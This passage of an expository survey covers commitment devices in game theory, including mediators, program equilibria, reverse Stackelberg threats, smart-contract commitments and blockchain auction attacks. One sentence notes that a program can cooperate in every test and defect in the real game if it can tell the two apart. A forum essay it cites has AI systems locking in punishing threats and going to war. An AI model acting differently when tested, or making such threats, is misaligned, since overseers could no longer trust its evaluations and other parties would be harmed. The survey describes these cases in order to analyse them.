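| **Player 1: fast** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 | 7, 2 |
| **Player 1: caution** | 1, 3 | 2.1, 2.1 | 6, 2 |
| **Player 1: stop** | 2, 7 | 2, 6 | 4, 4 |

A signal that both drivers can see picks one of four outcomes. Each driver has a 1/3 chance of going fast while the other stops, and a 1/6 chance of proceeding with caution while the other stops. If both obey, each gets an average of (7 + 2)/3 + (6 + 2)/6 = 4⅓.

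A driver who ignores the signal faces an opponent who stops half the time, goes fast a third of the time and uses caution a sixth of the time. Always going fast then has an expected payoff of 7/2 + 0 + 3/6 = 4, compared with about 3.68 for always using caution and 3 for always stopping. Both drivers therefore prefer to promise to obey the signal.

The players may regret the promise once they see the signal. Suppose the signal is "caution" for player 1 and "stop" for player 2. If the other obeys, player 1 gets 6 by obeying and 7 by going fast, while player 2 gets 2 by obeying and 3 by going fast. If both disobey, they crash and get 0. Sun and colleagues mention only the driver who hears "caution", and their text swaps the two players' labels. The same temptations arise with the roles reversed, so the problem affects a third of all draws.

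If each driver saw only its own instruction, a driver told to stop would no longer gain by disobeying. It would know only that the other driver goes fast with probability 2/3 and uses caution otherwise, so stopping would yield 2, compared with about 1.37 for caution and 1 for going fast. But a driver told to use caution would still know that the other will stop, and would still gain 1 by going fast. Sun and colleagues suggest that players could commit to destroying more than 1 unit of payoff if they disobey, which would deter both kinds of disobedience.

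But in this game, a better signal makes enforcement unnecessary. If the designer drops the two outcomes that involve caution and gives the other two equal odds, each driver averages 4.5 instead of 4⅓. Going fast is the best reply to a driver who stops, and stopping is the best reply to one who goes fast, so neither driver has a reason to disobey the signal. The objection matters more in games like Moulin and Vial's, where players who promise in advance to obey can get more than they would from any signal they would follow voluntarily.

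### The bribed mediator

The third claim is that a template gives too much power to whoever runs it. Suppose player 2 bribes the mediator to always announce that player 2 goes fast and player 1 stops. Player 2 now gets 7 instead of 4⅓, and player 1's payoff falls to 2. Player 2 could therefore pay the mediator up to 2⅔ per draw. Sun and colleagues put the mediator's possible profit at about 2.

One draw cannot expose the fraud, because an honest mediator would make the same announcement a third of the time. Ten such announcements in a row would be strong evidence, since an honest mediator would produce them in only about one in 59,000 sets of ten. But even if player 1 knew about the bribe, it would still stop, because stopping is its best reply to a driver who goes fast. The improved signal has the same weakness, and the bribe there is worth up to 2.5.

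A mediator that controls the players' actions can do more damage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it could defect on behalf of the player who bribed it and cooperate on behalf of the other, who would get a payoff of 0.

Auctions are a more familiar case. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. An auctioneer who has seen bids of 10 and 6 can invent a bid of 9 and collect 9 instead of 6. *Conditional Recall* cites Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li's finding that many standard auctions are unworkable without further commitment devices because auctioneers exploit their information this way. Sun and colleagues warn that even an honest mediator could fail if an attacker blocks messages to it. If the mediator in the Prisoner's Dilemma receives a message from only one of two willing players, it defects for that player.

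The players can sometimes do without a third party. *The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (2023) explains that a mediator can be any technology or procedure that commits in advance to how it generates its messages, such as a smart contract. In the Stop Light Game, the sealed envelopes described earlier are enough to produce the improved signal, so there is no third party to bribe. Player 1 goes if the numbers match, and player 2 goes if they differ.

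This works because both drivers are allowed to see the result. The best signal for Chicken is harder to replace, because the players need a procedure that shows each of them only their own part of the signal. *Cryptographic Implications for Artificially Mediated Games* (2010) sets the same condition for a machine that replaces the mediator.

*On Unconditionally Secure Multiparty Computation for Realizing Correlated Equilibria in Games* (Wang, Rane and Ishwar, 2013) works out which joint distributions players can generate securely by exchanging messages, depending on whether they can speak simultaneously or must take turns. A game may not require security against malicious players, and with some payoffs, many more distributions become possible if the procedure only has to withstand players who act in their own interest. *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator* (2025) states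 that with at least five players and complete information, a limited number of rounds of conversation can replace the mediator of any correlated equilibrium.

These procedures replace only the signal. A mediator that acts for the players also needs something, such as a smart contract, to enforce its rule.

### What programs depend on

Programs that compare texts are more brittle than a mediator in one way. Cooper and colleagues stress that two slightly different versions of CliqueBot defect against each other. Comparing the parameters of two neural networks would not help, because different parameters can represent the same behavior, as Lin and colleagues note.

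Peters and Szentes write that no program can avoid this problem, since a program can respond only to how the other program is written. Oesterheld's simulating program is a counterexample, because it responds the same way to any two programs that behave alike.

Programs that search for proofs tolerate most rewording, but may not tolerate all of it. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that defects if it finds a proof that its opponent is one specific program, and otherwise cooperates. Against a FairBot with a limited search, it finds no such proof and cooperates, just as CooperateBot would. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot if its search limit is large enough, but nobody knows whether it cooperates with this program. To do so, FairBot would have to prove that the program's search fails, and whether such a proof fits within FairBot's limit is connected to an open problem about the length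 of proofs.

Simulation and proof also require access to the program that will actually play. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player wants. Duclaux and colleagues show that if players choose their programs without randomizing, the equilibrium outcomes are then exactly the pure-strategy equilibrium outcomes of the base game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

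Testing a program without seeing its code can be misleading. The owner can write it to cooperate in every test and defect in the real game, if the program can tell a test from the real game.

A cautious program could settle for probabilities and cooperate if, for example, it assigns a 90% chance to the opponent being one of the programs that provably cooperate with it. But it then loses FairBot's protection against exploitation, because the opponent may be a defector that resembles those programs.

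Access to the code may still not be enough. Glass (2026) describes a 2013 open tournament in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* in which programs received each other's source code. Analyzing the code worked so badly that the top three programs ignored it and played randomly.

Glass therefore has players write their strategies in prose. In each round, one player either splits a sum of money equally or keeps it all, and a language model makes that choice by applying the player's text to the other player's. Paraphrasing a strategy need not change the result, but the model may misread it. Glass measures payoffs on a logarithmic scale, so each extra unit of money is worth less than the one before. With 60 units at stake, receiving half raises a player's payoff by about 3.43, while giving half away lowers it by about 0.68. A player whose generous strategy the model mistakes for a selfish one therefore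 loses about five times as much as a player whose strategy shares by mistake.

Programs can also depend on commitments outside the model. Sun and colleagues consider two cars that inspect each other's programs and agree to follow the original traffic signal if the programs match. A car that reads "caution" as "fast" does better than one that reads it correctly, and its owner might be able to cause this misreading without changing the program. Inspecting the programs helps only if both cars receive the same inputs and interpret them the same way.

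### Four changes to the Prisoner's Dilemma

The five kinds of language can be compared by starting with a commitment in each that supports mutual cooperation in the running example, and then making four changes:

1. The payoff for defecting against a cooperator rises from 5 to 7.
2. The platform renames action C "share".
3. A third player joins. In the three-player game that Tewolde and colleagues used, everyone gets 1.5 if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. A lone defector gets 2 and leaves the others with 1 each.
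4. The opponent replaces its commitment with one that behaves identically but has a different text.

| Commitment | Higher payoff for defecting | Renamed action | Third player | Different text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Holds | Needs one edit to the shared rule | Holds if the rule says "everyone" | Holds, since players write nothing |
| Matching guards with a selector | Holds | Each player edits its own guard | Fails until the guards name the newcomer | Holds |
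| Finite-state machine | Grim trigger needs more patience; tit-for-tat fails | Each player edits its own machine | Fails until the machines react to the newcomer | Holds |
| First-order contract that compares codes | Holds | Both players must make identical edits | Holds if it says "every other player" | Fails |
| Program that compares texts | Holds | Both players must make identical edits | Holds if it checks every text it receives | Fails |
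| Program that simulates the opponent once | Fails | Each player edits its own program | Needs a new design | Holds |
| Program that searches for a proof | Holds | Each player edits its own program | Holds if it needs a proof about every other player | Usually holds |

Most of the commitments still hold at the higher payoff because a player who deviates still faces defection and gets at most 1. Two grim triggers now need a discount factor of at least ⅔ instead of ½. Tit-for-tat fails no matter how patient the players are, because a player who defects once gains 4 immediately and loses at most 3 in the next round.

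The simulating program fails for a related reason. The opponent's real action is independent of its simulated one, so an opponent that cooperates five times in six can average about 3.08 instead of the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. Cooper and colleagues' programs, which share random numbers, can still support (3, 3).

These failures come from thin margins, not from a lack of expressivity. The best signal for Chicken is fragile for the same reason. The mediator's rule has a wider margin, because a player's payoff drops from 3 to 1 if they leave.

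A commitment that survives the change in payoff may no longer be the best one available. With the new payoff, a mediator that tosses a coin to decide who defects could give each player 3.5 on average. None of the commitments in the table would adjust, because none takes the payoffs as an input. A designer can recalculate a mediator's rule and publish the new version once, while players with separate commitments each have to replace their own.

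Renaming an action makes no real difference if everyone updates consistently. Duclaux and colleagues prove a version of this for programs that search for proofs, showing that exchanging C and D throughout both programs exchanges the actions they take. But if players update separately, one CliqueBot might end up with "share" and the other with "Share", and they would then defect against each other. Peters and Szentes's contracts refer to actions by number, so they need no edit if the numbers stay the same, but any of the other designs could use numbers too.

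Expressivity matters most when the third player joins. A guard that refers only to player 2 lets the newcomer defect and collect a payoff of 2. In propositional logic, somebody has to add the newcomer by name, and a finite-state machine needs new transitions for the newcomer's actions. First-order logic can say "every other player", and a program can loop through all the texts it receives. A mediator can also cover the newcomer with a fixed rule that cooperates only if everyone delegates, but if different players needed different punishments, the mediator would need a new entry for the newcomer.

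The simulating program needs the change described earlier, which is to run one of the other players chosen at random.

Exact matching makes commitments fragile to rewording, whatever the language. The propositional guards of van der Hoek and colleagues are much less expressive than programs, yet rewording never breaks them. CliqueBot does break when reworded, although its author could have written a more tolerant program in the same language. Even mediators can have this problem. If the players delegate to two different mediators with the same rule, each mediator has only one delegator and defects, so both players get 1.

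None of the four changes gives the players an opponent with different habits. Tewolde and colleagues found that repeating the game led language models to cooperate, but that this cooperation fell sharply when the models' partners varied. The two mechanisms that worked best, mediators and payment contracts, are fairly rigid templates, but the comparison did not include programs.

The table also assumes that every device is honest, and a more expressive language does not make that assumption safer. A platform that secretly runs a different program from the one a player submitted can do as much harm as a bribed mediator.

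## Who commits first and who gains

Even when every commitment device is honest, an agent can use a commitment to gain at the others' expense. The conditional commitments that make cooperation possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma can also be used to make threats, and the player who commits first is usually best placed to do so.

### Leaders and followers

In 1934 the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described a firm that commits to a plan and a competitor that observes the plan and responds. In Stackelberg play, a leader commits to an action, or to a random choice with fixed odds, and a follower makes its best reply.

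Suppose player 1 leads in the Prisoner's Dilemma and commits to cooperating with probability *p*. Player 2 defects whatever *p* is, so player 1's expected payoff is 1 − *p*. Player 1 does best by setting *p* to 0, and both players get 1, as they would without commitments.

In reverse Stackelberg play, the leader instead commits to a response to each of the follower's actions. If player 1, the leader, can promise only definite actions, its best promise is to match player 2's action, and both get 3. If it can also promise probabilities, it does better by promising to defect if player 2 defects and to cooperate with probability *p* if player 2 cooperates. Player 2 then gets 3*p* from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates if *p* is above ⅓. With *p* just above ⅓, player 1 gets 5 − 2*p*, or almost 4⅓, and player 2 gets barely more than 1, so adding probabilities to the commitment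 language moves nearly all the gains from cooperation to the leader.

The follower in this game is at least no worse off than without commitments. That is not true in general. Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn (2012), in *Reverse Stackelberg Games, Part I*, give an example in which the leader chooses a number *x*, the follower chooses a number *y*, and each wants to keep its own cost low. The leader's cost is (*y* − 5)² + *x*², and the follower's is *x*² + *y*² − *xy*. The three ways of playing lead to very different results:

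| Order of play | *x* | *y* | Leader's cost | Follower's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Stackelberg | 2 | 1 | 20 | 3 |
| Reverse Stackelberg | 0 | 5 | 0 | 25 |

In the last row, the leader announces that it will set *x* to 2*y* − 10. If the follower stayed at 0, the leader would set *x* to −10 and the follower's cost would be 100, so the follower does best to choose 5. The leader then gets its ideal outcome, and the follower no longer gets its own. Groot and colleagues note that contract theory usually lets the follower withdraw from a bad deal, but that the reverse Stackelberg models they survey do not directly include this option.

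Reading the other player's plan does not protect the follower either. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) considers a player who can simulate an opponent that will see and respond to its action. The opponent can punish every action except one so harshly that the simulating player gets only what it could guarantee itself. That player then has no reason to run the simulation, so any cooperation that relied on it fails, and the opponent can lose the deal by demanding too much. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) finds that simulation helps both players when lack of trust is the only obstacle, but in other games it can help one at the other's expense or harm both.

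### When going first is an advantage

A leader who must commit to a definite action can lose by going first, as in Matching Pennies. A leader who can commit to a coin toss in that game avoids the disadvantage. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove more generally that, with two players, a leader who can commit to odds does at least as well as in the Nash and correlated equilibria of the simultaneous game. Most of their conclusions fail with three or more players.

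A player can benefit from leading but benefit even more from following. In a simple model of two competing firms, von Stengel finds that either both firms want to move first or both want to move second, which makes it hard to explain how they would settle on an order.

### Absolute commitments

Smart contracts let several players commit in turn, each with conditions on the others' commitments. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models a contract as a cut in the game tree, the diagram of every possible sequence of moves. A player who deploys a contract removes some of its own later moves. The players deploy their contracts in a fixed order, and an earlier contract can make its cut depend on later ones. This is Stackelberg play with one contract and reverse Stackelberg play with two.

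*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) calls such commitments absolute because they are irrevocable and can depend on the content of other commitments. Its example is the letters in which each British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Retaliation would no longer save anyone, but the possibility that a letter orders it deters an attacker.

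Now suppose the enemy can read the letters and has already ordered its own submarines to strike if the prime minister orders retaliation. The prime minister must then either provoke an attack or forbid retaliation and leave Britain without a deterrent. But if Britain commits first, it can declare that it will attack unless its enemies rule out retaliation in their own orders. Landis and Schwartzbach expect the enemies to comply, after which all the submarines can go home.

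Such a threat needs very little computation. By Rice's theorem, no contract can work out how every other contract will behave, but Landis and Schwartzbach point out that the threatening contract only has to check whether the other player has deployed one exact text. CliqueBot makes the same comparison to decide whether to cooperate.

### Calculating what the leader can demand

For two players who see every move, Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give an efficient algorithm. It starts at the ends of the game tree and works backwards, listing the outcomes that the first player to commit can bring about:

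1. At an end point, the list contains only that outcome.
2. Where the leader moves, the list combines those of the branches below. It also includes any other outcome below that the follower prefers to something on the combined list, because the leader can threaten the worse outcome unless the follower commits to the better one.
3. Where the follower moves, an outcome in one branch stays on the list only if the follower prefers it to some listed outcome in the other branch.

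The leader then picks its favorite from the final list. Landis and Schwartzbach apply this to a game in which agent 2 can give agent 1 a coin or keep it, after which agent 1 can trigger nuclear annihilation. Without commitments, agent 2 keeps the coin, because agent 1 would never carry out the threat. But agent 2 prefers losing the coin to annihilation, so handing it over is on the list. Agent 1 therefore commits to triggering annihilation unless it gets the coin, and agent 2 hands the coin over.

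The algorithm's running time is at most proportional to the number of positions in the tree times the number of end points. But Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach prove that finding the equilibrium is PSPACE-hard when the chain of contracts can be any length, even if the players see every move. If some moves are hidden, the problem is already NP-complete with three players and one contract. They conjecture that it is also NP-complete with three contracts and no hidden moves.

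In the proof for hidden moves, the first player's cuts set the variables of a logical formula to true or false, and the other players' incentives lead them to evaluate it. Each additional contract lets another player set some of the variables, with some players trying to make the formula true and others false. An agent joining a long chain of contracts may therefore be unable, in practice, to work out what it will get.

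### Games that commitments leave unaffected

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if adding absolute commitments, in any order, leaves its equilibrium payoffs unchanged. A game is trivially resilient if its equilibrium is every player's favorite outcome. Checking resilience is PSPACE-hard in general but efficient for two-player games in which both players see every move.

Two escrow designs, in which a smart contract holds the payment during a sale, show how subtle the property is. In the first, the seller publishes a digital fingerprint of the item, and both sides pay a deposit. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the contract compares the item with the fingerprint, and if they match, the buyer loses their deposit.

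Suppose the item is worth 10 to the buyer, the price is 5 and the deposit is 3. In an ordinary sale the buyer gains 5. But a seller who commits first can refuse to send the item unless the buyer commits to falsely disputing it. The buyer then gains 10 − 5 − 3 = 2, which is better than nothing, so it complies. The seller earns the same as in an honest sale, so the attack requires a seller who will harm the buyer for no extra profit. A larger deposit would stop the attack in this simplified version, but in the full version the seller can make the threat whatever the deposit is.

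The second design sends disputes to an outside judge who is sometimes wrong. A false dispute might now cost the seller its payment, so the seller has no reason to demand one. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that this design is resilient.

They also prove that a game that is resilient when a given number of players can commit stays resilient when fewer can. The converse fails. In one of their examples, a single commitment changes nothing, but two commitments let one player threaten another. A third player can protect the victim by committing first to a threat against the threat, but cannot help if it commits last.

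### Bidders who commit against the seller

A commitment can harm someone outside the group that makes it. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) studies auctions for space in a block, the batch of transactions that a blockchain adds at one time. Suppose a block has two places, and three bidders value a place at 6, 8 and 10. Normally the two highest bidders each pay just over 6.

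The highest bidder can instead commit to bidding almost nothing if the others commit to bidding even less, and to bidding normally otherwise. The other two then enter a lottery for the second place. All three bidders gain:

| | Normal auction | With the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder with value 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Bidder with value 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Bidder with value 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Seller's revenue | 12 | 0 |

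The second bidder complies because half of 8 is more than the 2 it would gain in the normal auction. If the lowest value were 3 instead of 6, that bidder would gain 5 in the normal auction and refuse. The attack therefore needs values that are fairly close together, although the leader can win over a few reluctant bidders by promising them places too. Landis and Schwartzbach show that the attack works in theory against the fee system of Ethereum, a major blockchain, when competition for space is not too high. They do not report anyone using it.

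### Those who order the transactions

On a public blockchain, whoever arranges the transactions may see a commitment before it binds. On Ethereum, specialist firms called builders arrange them. Traders called searchers look for profitable opportunities and send builders bundles of transactions, offering a tip for each bundle included. A builder can read a bundle, make the same trade itself and leave the searcher's bundle out. The searcher then pays no tip but loses the opportunity.

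*Imperfect Commitment in Maximal Extractable Value Auctions* (Adadurov, Barseghyan and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much builders could gain this way. Its data cover 2.2 million transactions from September 2024 to August 2025, which extracted $168.5 million in value and paid $101.3 million in tips.

The estimate relies on a model of how searchers respond to the danger of being copied. If a builder could capture 74% of a $1,000 opportunity by copying it, a tip of $740 would remove the incentive to copy. In the model, searchers with valuable opportunities tip this much, so the researchers use the average share tipped on the most valuable opportunities to estimate the share a builder could capture. For each transaction, they then calculate how far the amount a builder could capture exceeds the actual tip. The total is $49.4 million, or 48.8% of all tips.

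| Type of opportunity | Estimated share a builder could capture | Tips paid | Surplus exposed to builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich (trading just before and after someone else's trade) | 90–95% | $57.8 million | $7.3 million |
| Arbitrage between markets | 74% | $18.3 million | $24.3 million |
| Backrun (trading just after someone else's trade) | 70% | $18.3 million | $5.5 million |
| Liquidation of a loan | 88% | $7.0 million | $12.4 million |

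Sandwich attacks leave little to steal because competition already pushes tips close to the attacks' full value. The finding for liquidations is the least certain because the data include only 4,759 of them.

The total estimates what builders could gain by cheating, since the researchers do not observe how often they cheat. It may also be too high, because much of the arbitrage figure comes from a few very valuable transactions with low tips, where the model predicts high ones. The searchers may have tipped little because they trusted their builders, or because the trades were harder to copy than the averages suggest.

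A forum post on the study, also titled *Imperfect Commitment in Maximal Extractable Value Auctions*, breaks the total down by builder. About $23.0 million passed through BuilderNet, which runs in secure hardware that prevents its operators from reading bundles in a usable form. The remaining $26 million or so passed through builders that could have copied the trades.

The post also analyzes whether the fear of losing future business would keep builders honest. If searchers had a 10% chance of detecting a theft, beaverbuild, one of the two largest builders, would stay honest only if it valued income a year away at least 65% as much as income today. With a 1% chance, the figure is 96%. These thresholds are probably too strict, because the calculation assumes the builder takes the whole period's gains at once and risks detection only once. Spreading the gains over twelve months lowers the thresholds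 to about 1% and 59%. Detection is difficult, though, because a searcher cannot distinguish a stolen trade from a lost auction.

### Changing the timing or the audience

Some remedies reduce these advantages without making commitments less expressive. The simplest is for everyone to commit simultaneously, as in the models of Kalai and colleagues and of Tennenholtz. Nobody can then fix a demand before the others commit, so the first mover's advantage comes from the order of commitment as well as the language.

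Simultaneous commitments can still clash, since the folk theorem doesn't single out one agreement for players to choose. *The Commitment Races problem*, a forum essay about advanced AI systems, argues that agents who expect others to give in to threats have a reason to commit before thinking carefully. In Aumann's version of Chicken, the first driver to commit to daring gets 7. If both commit to daring before learning the other's choice, they crash and get 0. In the essay's example, two AI systems each commit to punishing unfair demands but use different formulas for a fair split. When they meet, each treats the other's demand as unfair and they go to war. The essay leaves open how serious the problem will be.

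Encryption can also hide a commitment until it binds. This prevents whoever orders the transactions from copying the commitment, and it doesn't restrict what the language can express if the devices can open and compare commitments afterwards. Searchers using BuilderNet tipped 12.3% of the value they extracted, the lowest share at any major builder. According to the forum post, they tipped less because they didn't have to pay extra to deter theft, although the unusually valuable trades sent there may explain part of the difference.

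Keeping a commitment secret permanently does lower expressivity, because nobody can make a promise or threat that depends on it. Permanent secrecy would protect the prime minister from an enemy whose orders depend on the letter, but it would also prevent Britain from proving that it had ordered retaliation.

### Deliberately using a weaker language

Other remedies directly restrict what commitments may refer to. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach define an independent contract as one that makes the same cut whatever contracts the others deploy. If every contract must be independent, the enemy cannot threaten a strike that depends on what the letter says. But the flexible lawyers in the divorce example could no longer recognize each other, so the spouses would lose their cooperative outcome. Independent contracts can still respond to moves in the game, so this rule would not stop agent 1 from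 demanding the coin.

The voluntary device spaces of Kalai and colleagues need a smaller restriction. This restriction protects each player's security level but does not make agreements fair, so player 1 could still demand almost 4⅓ in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Safe Pareto improvements must meet a higher standard, leaving nobody worse off.

The joint plans of Zhu and colleagues restrict the language further, because they cannot include a punishment for refusing. An agent that expects 1 from ordinary play can therefore refuse a plan that offers 1.1 and hope for a better one, but the language does not require the other agent to propose one.
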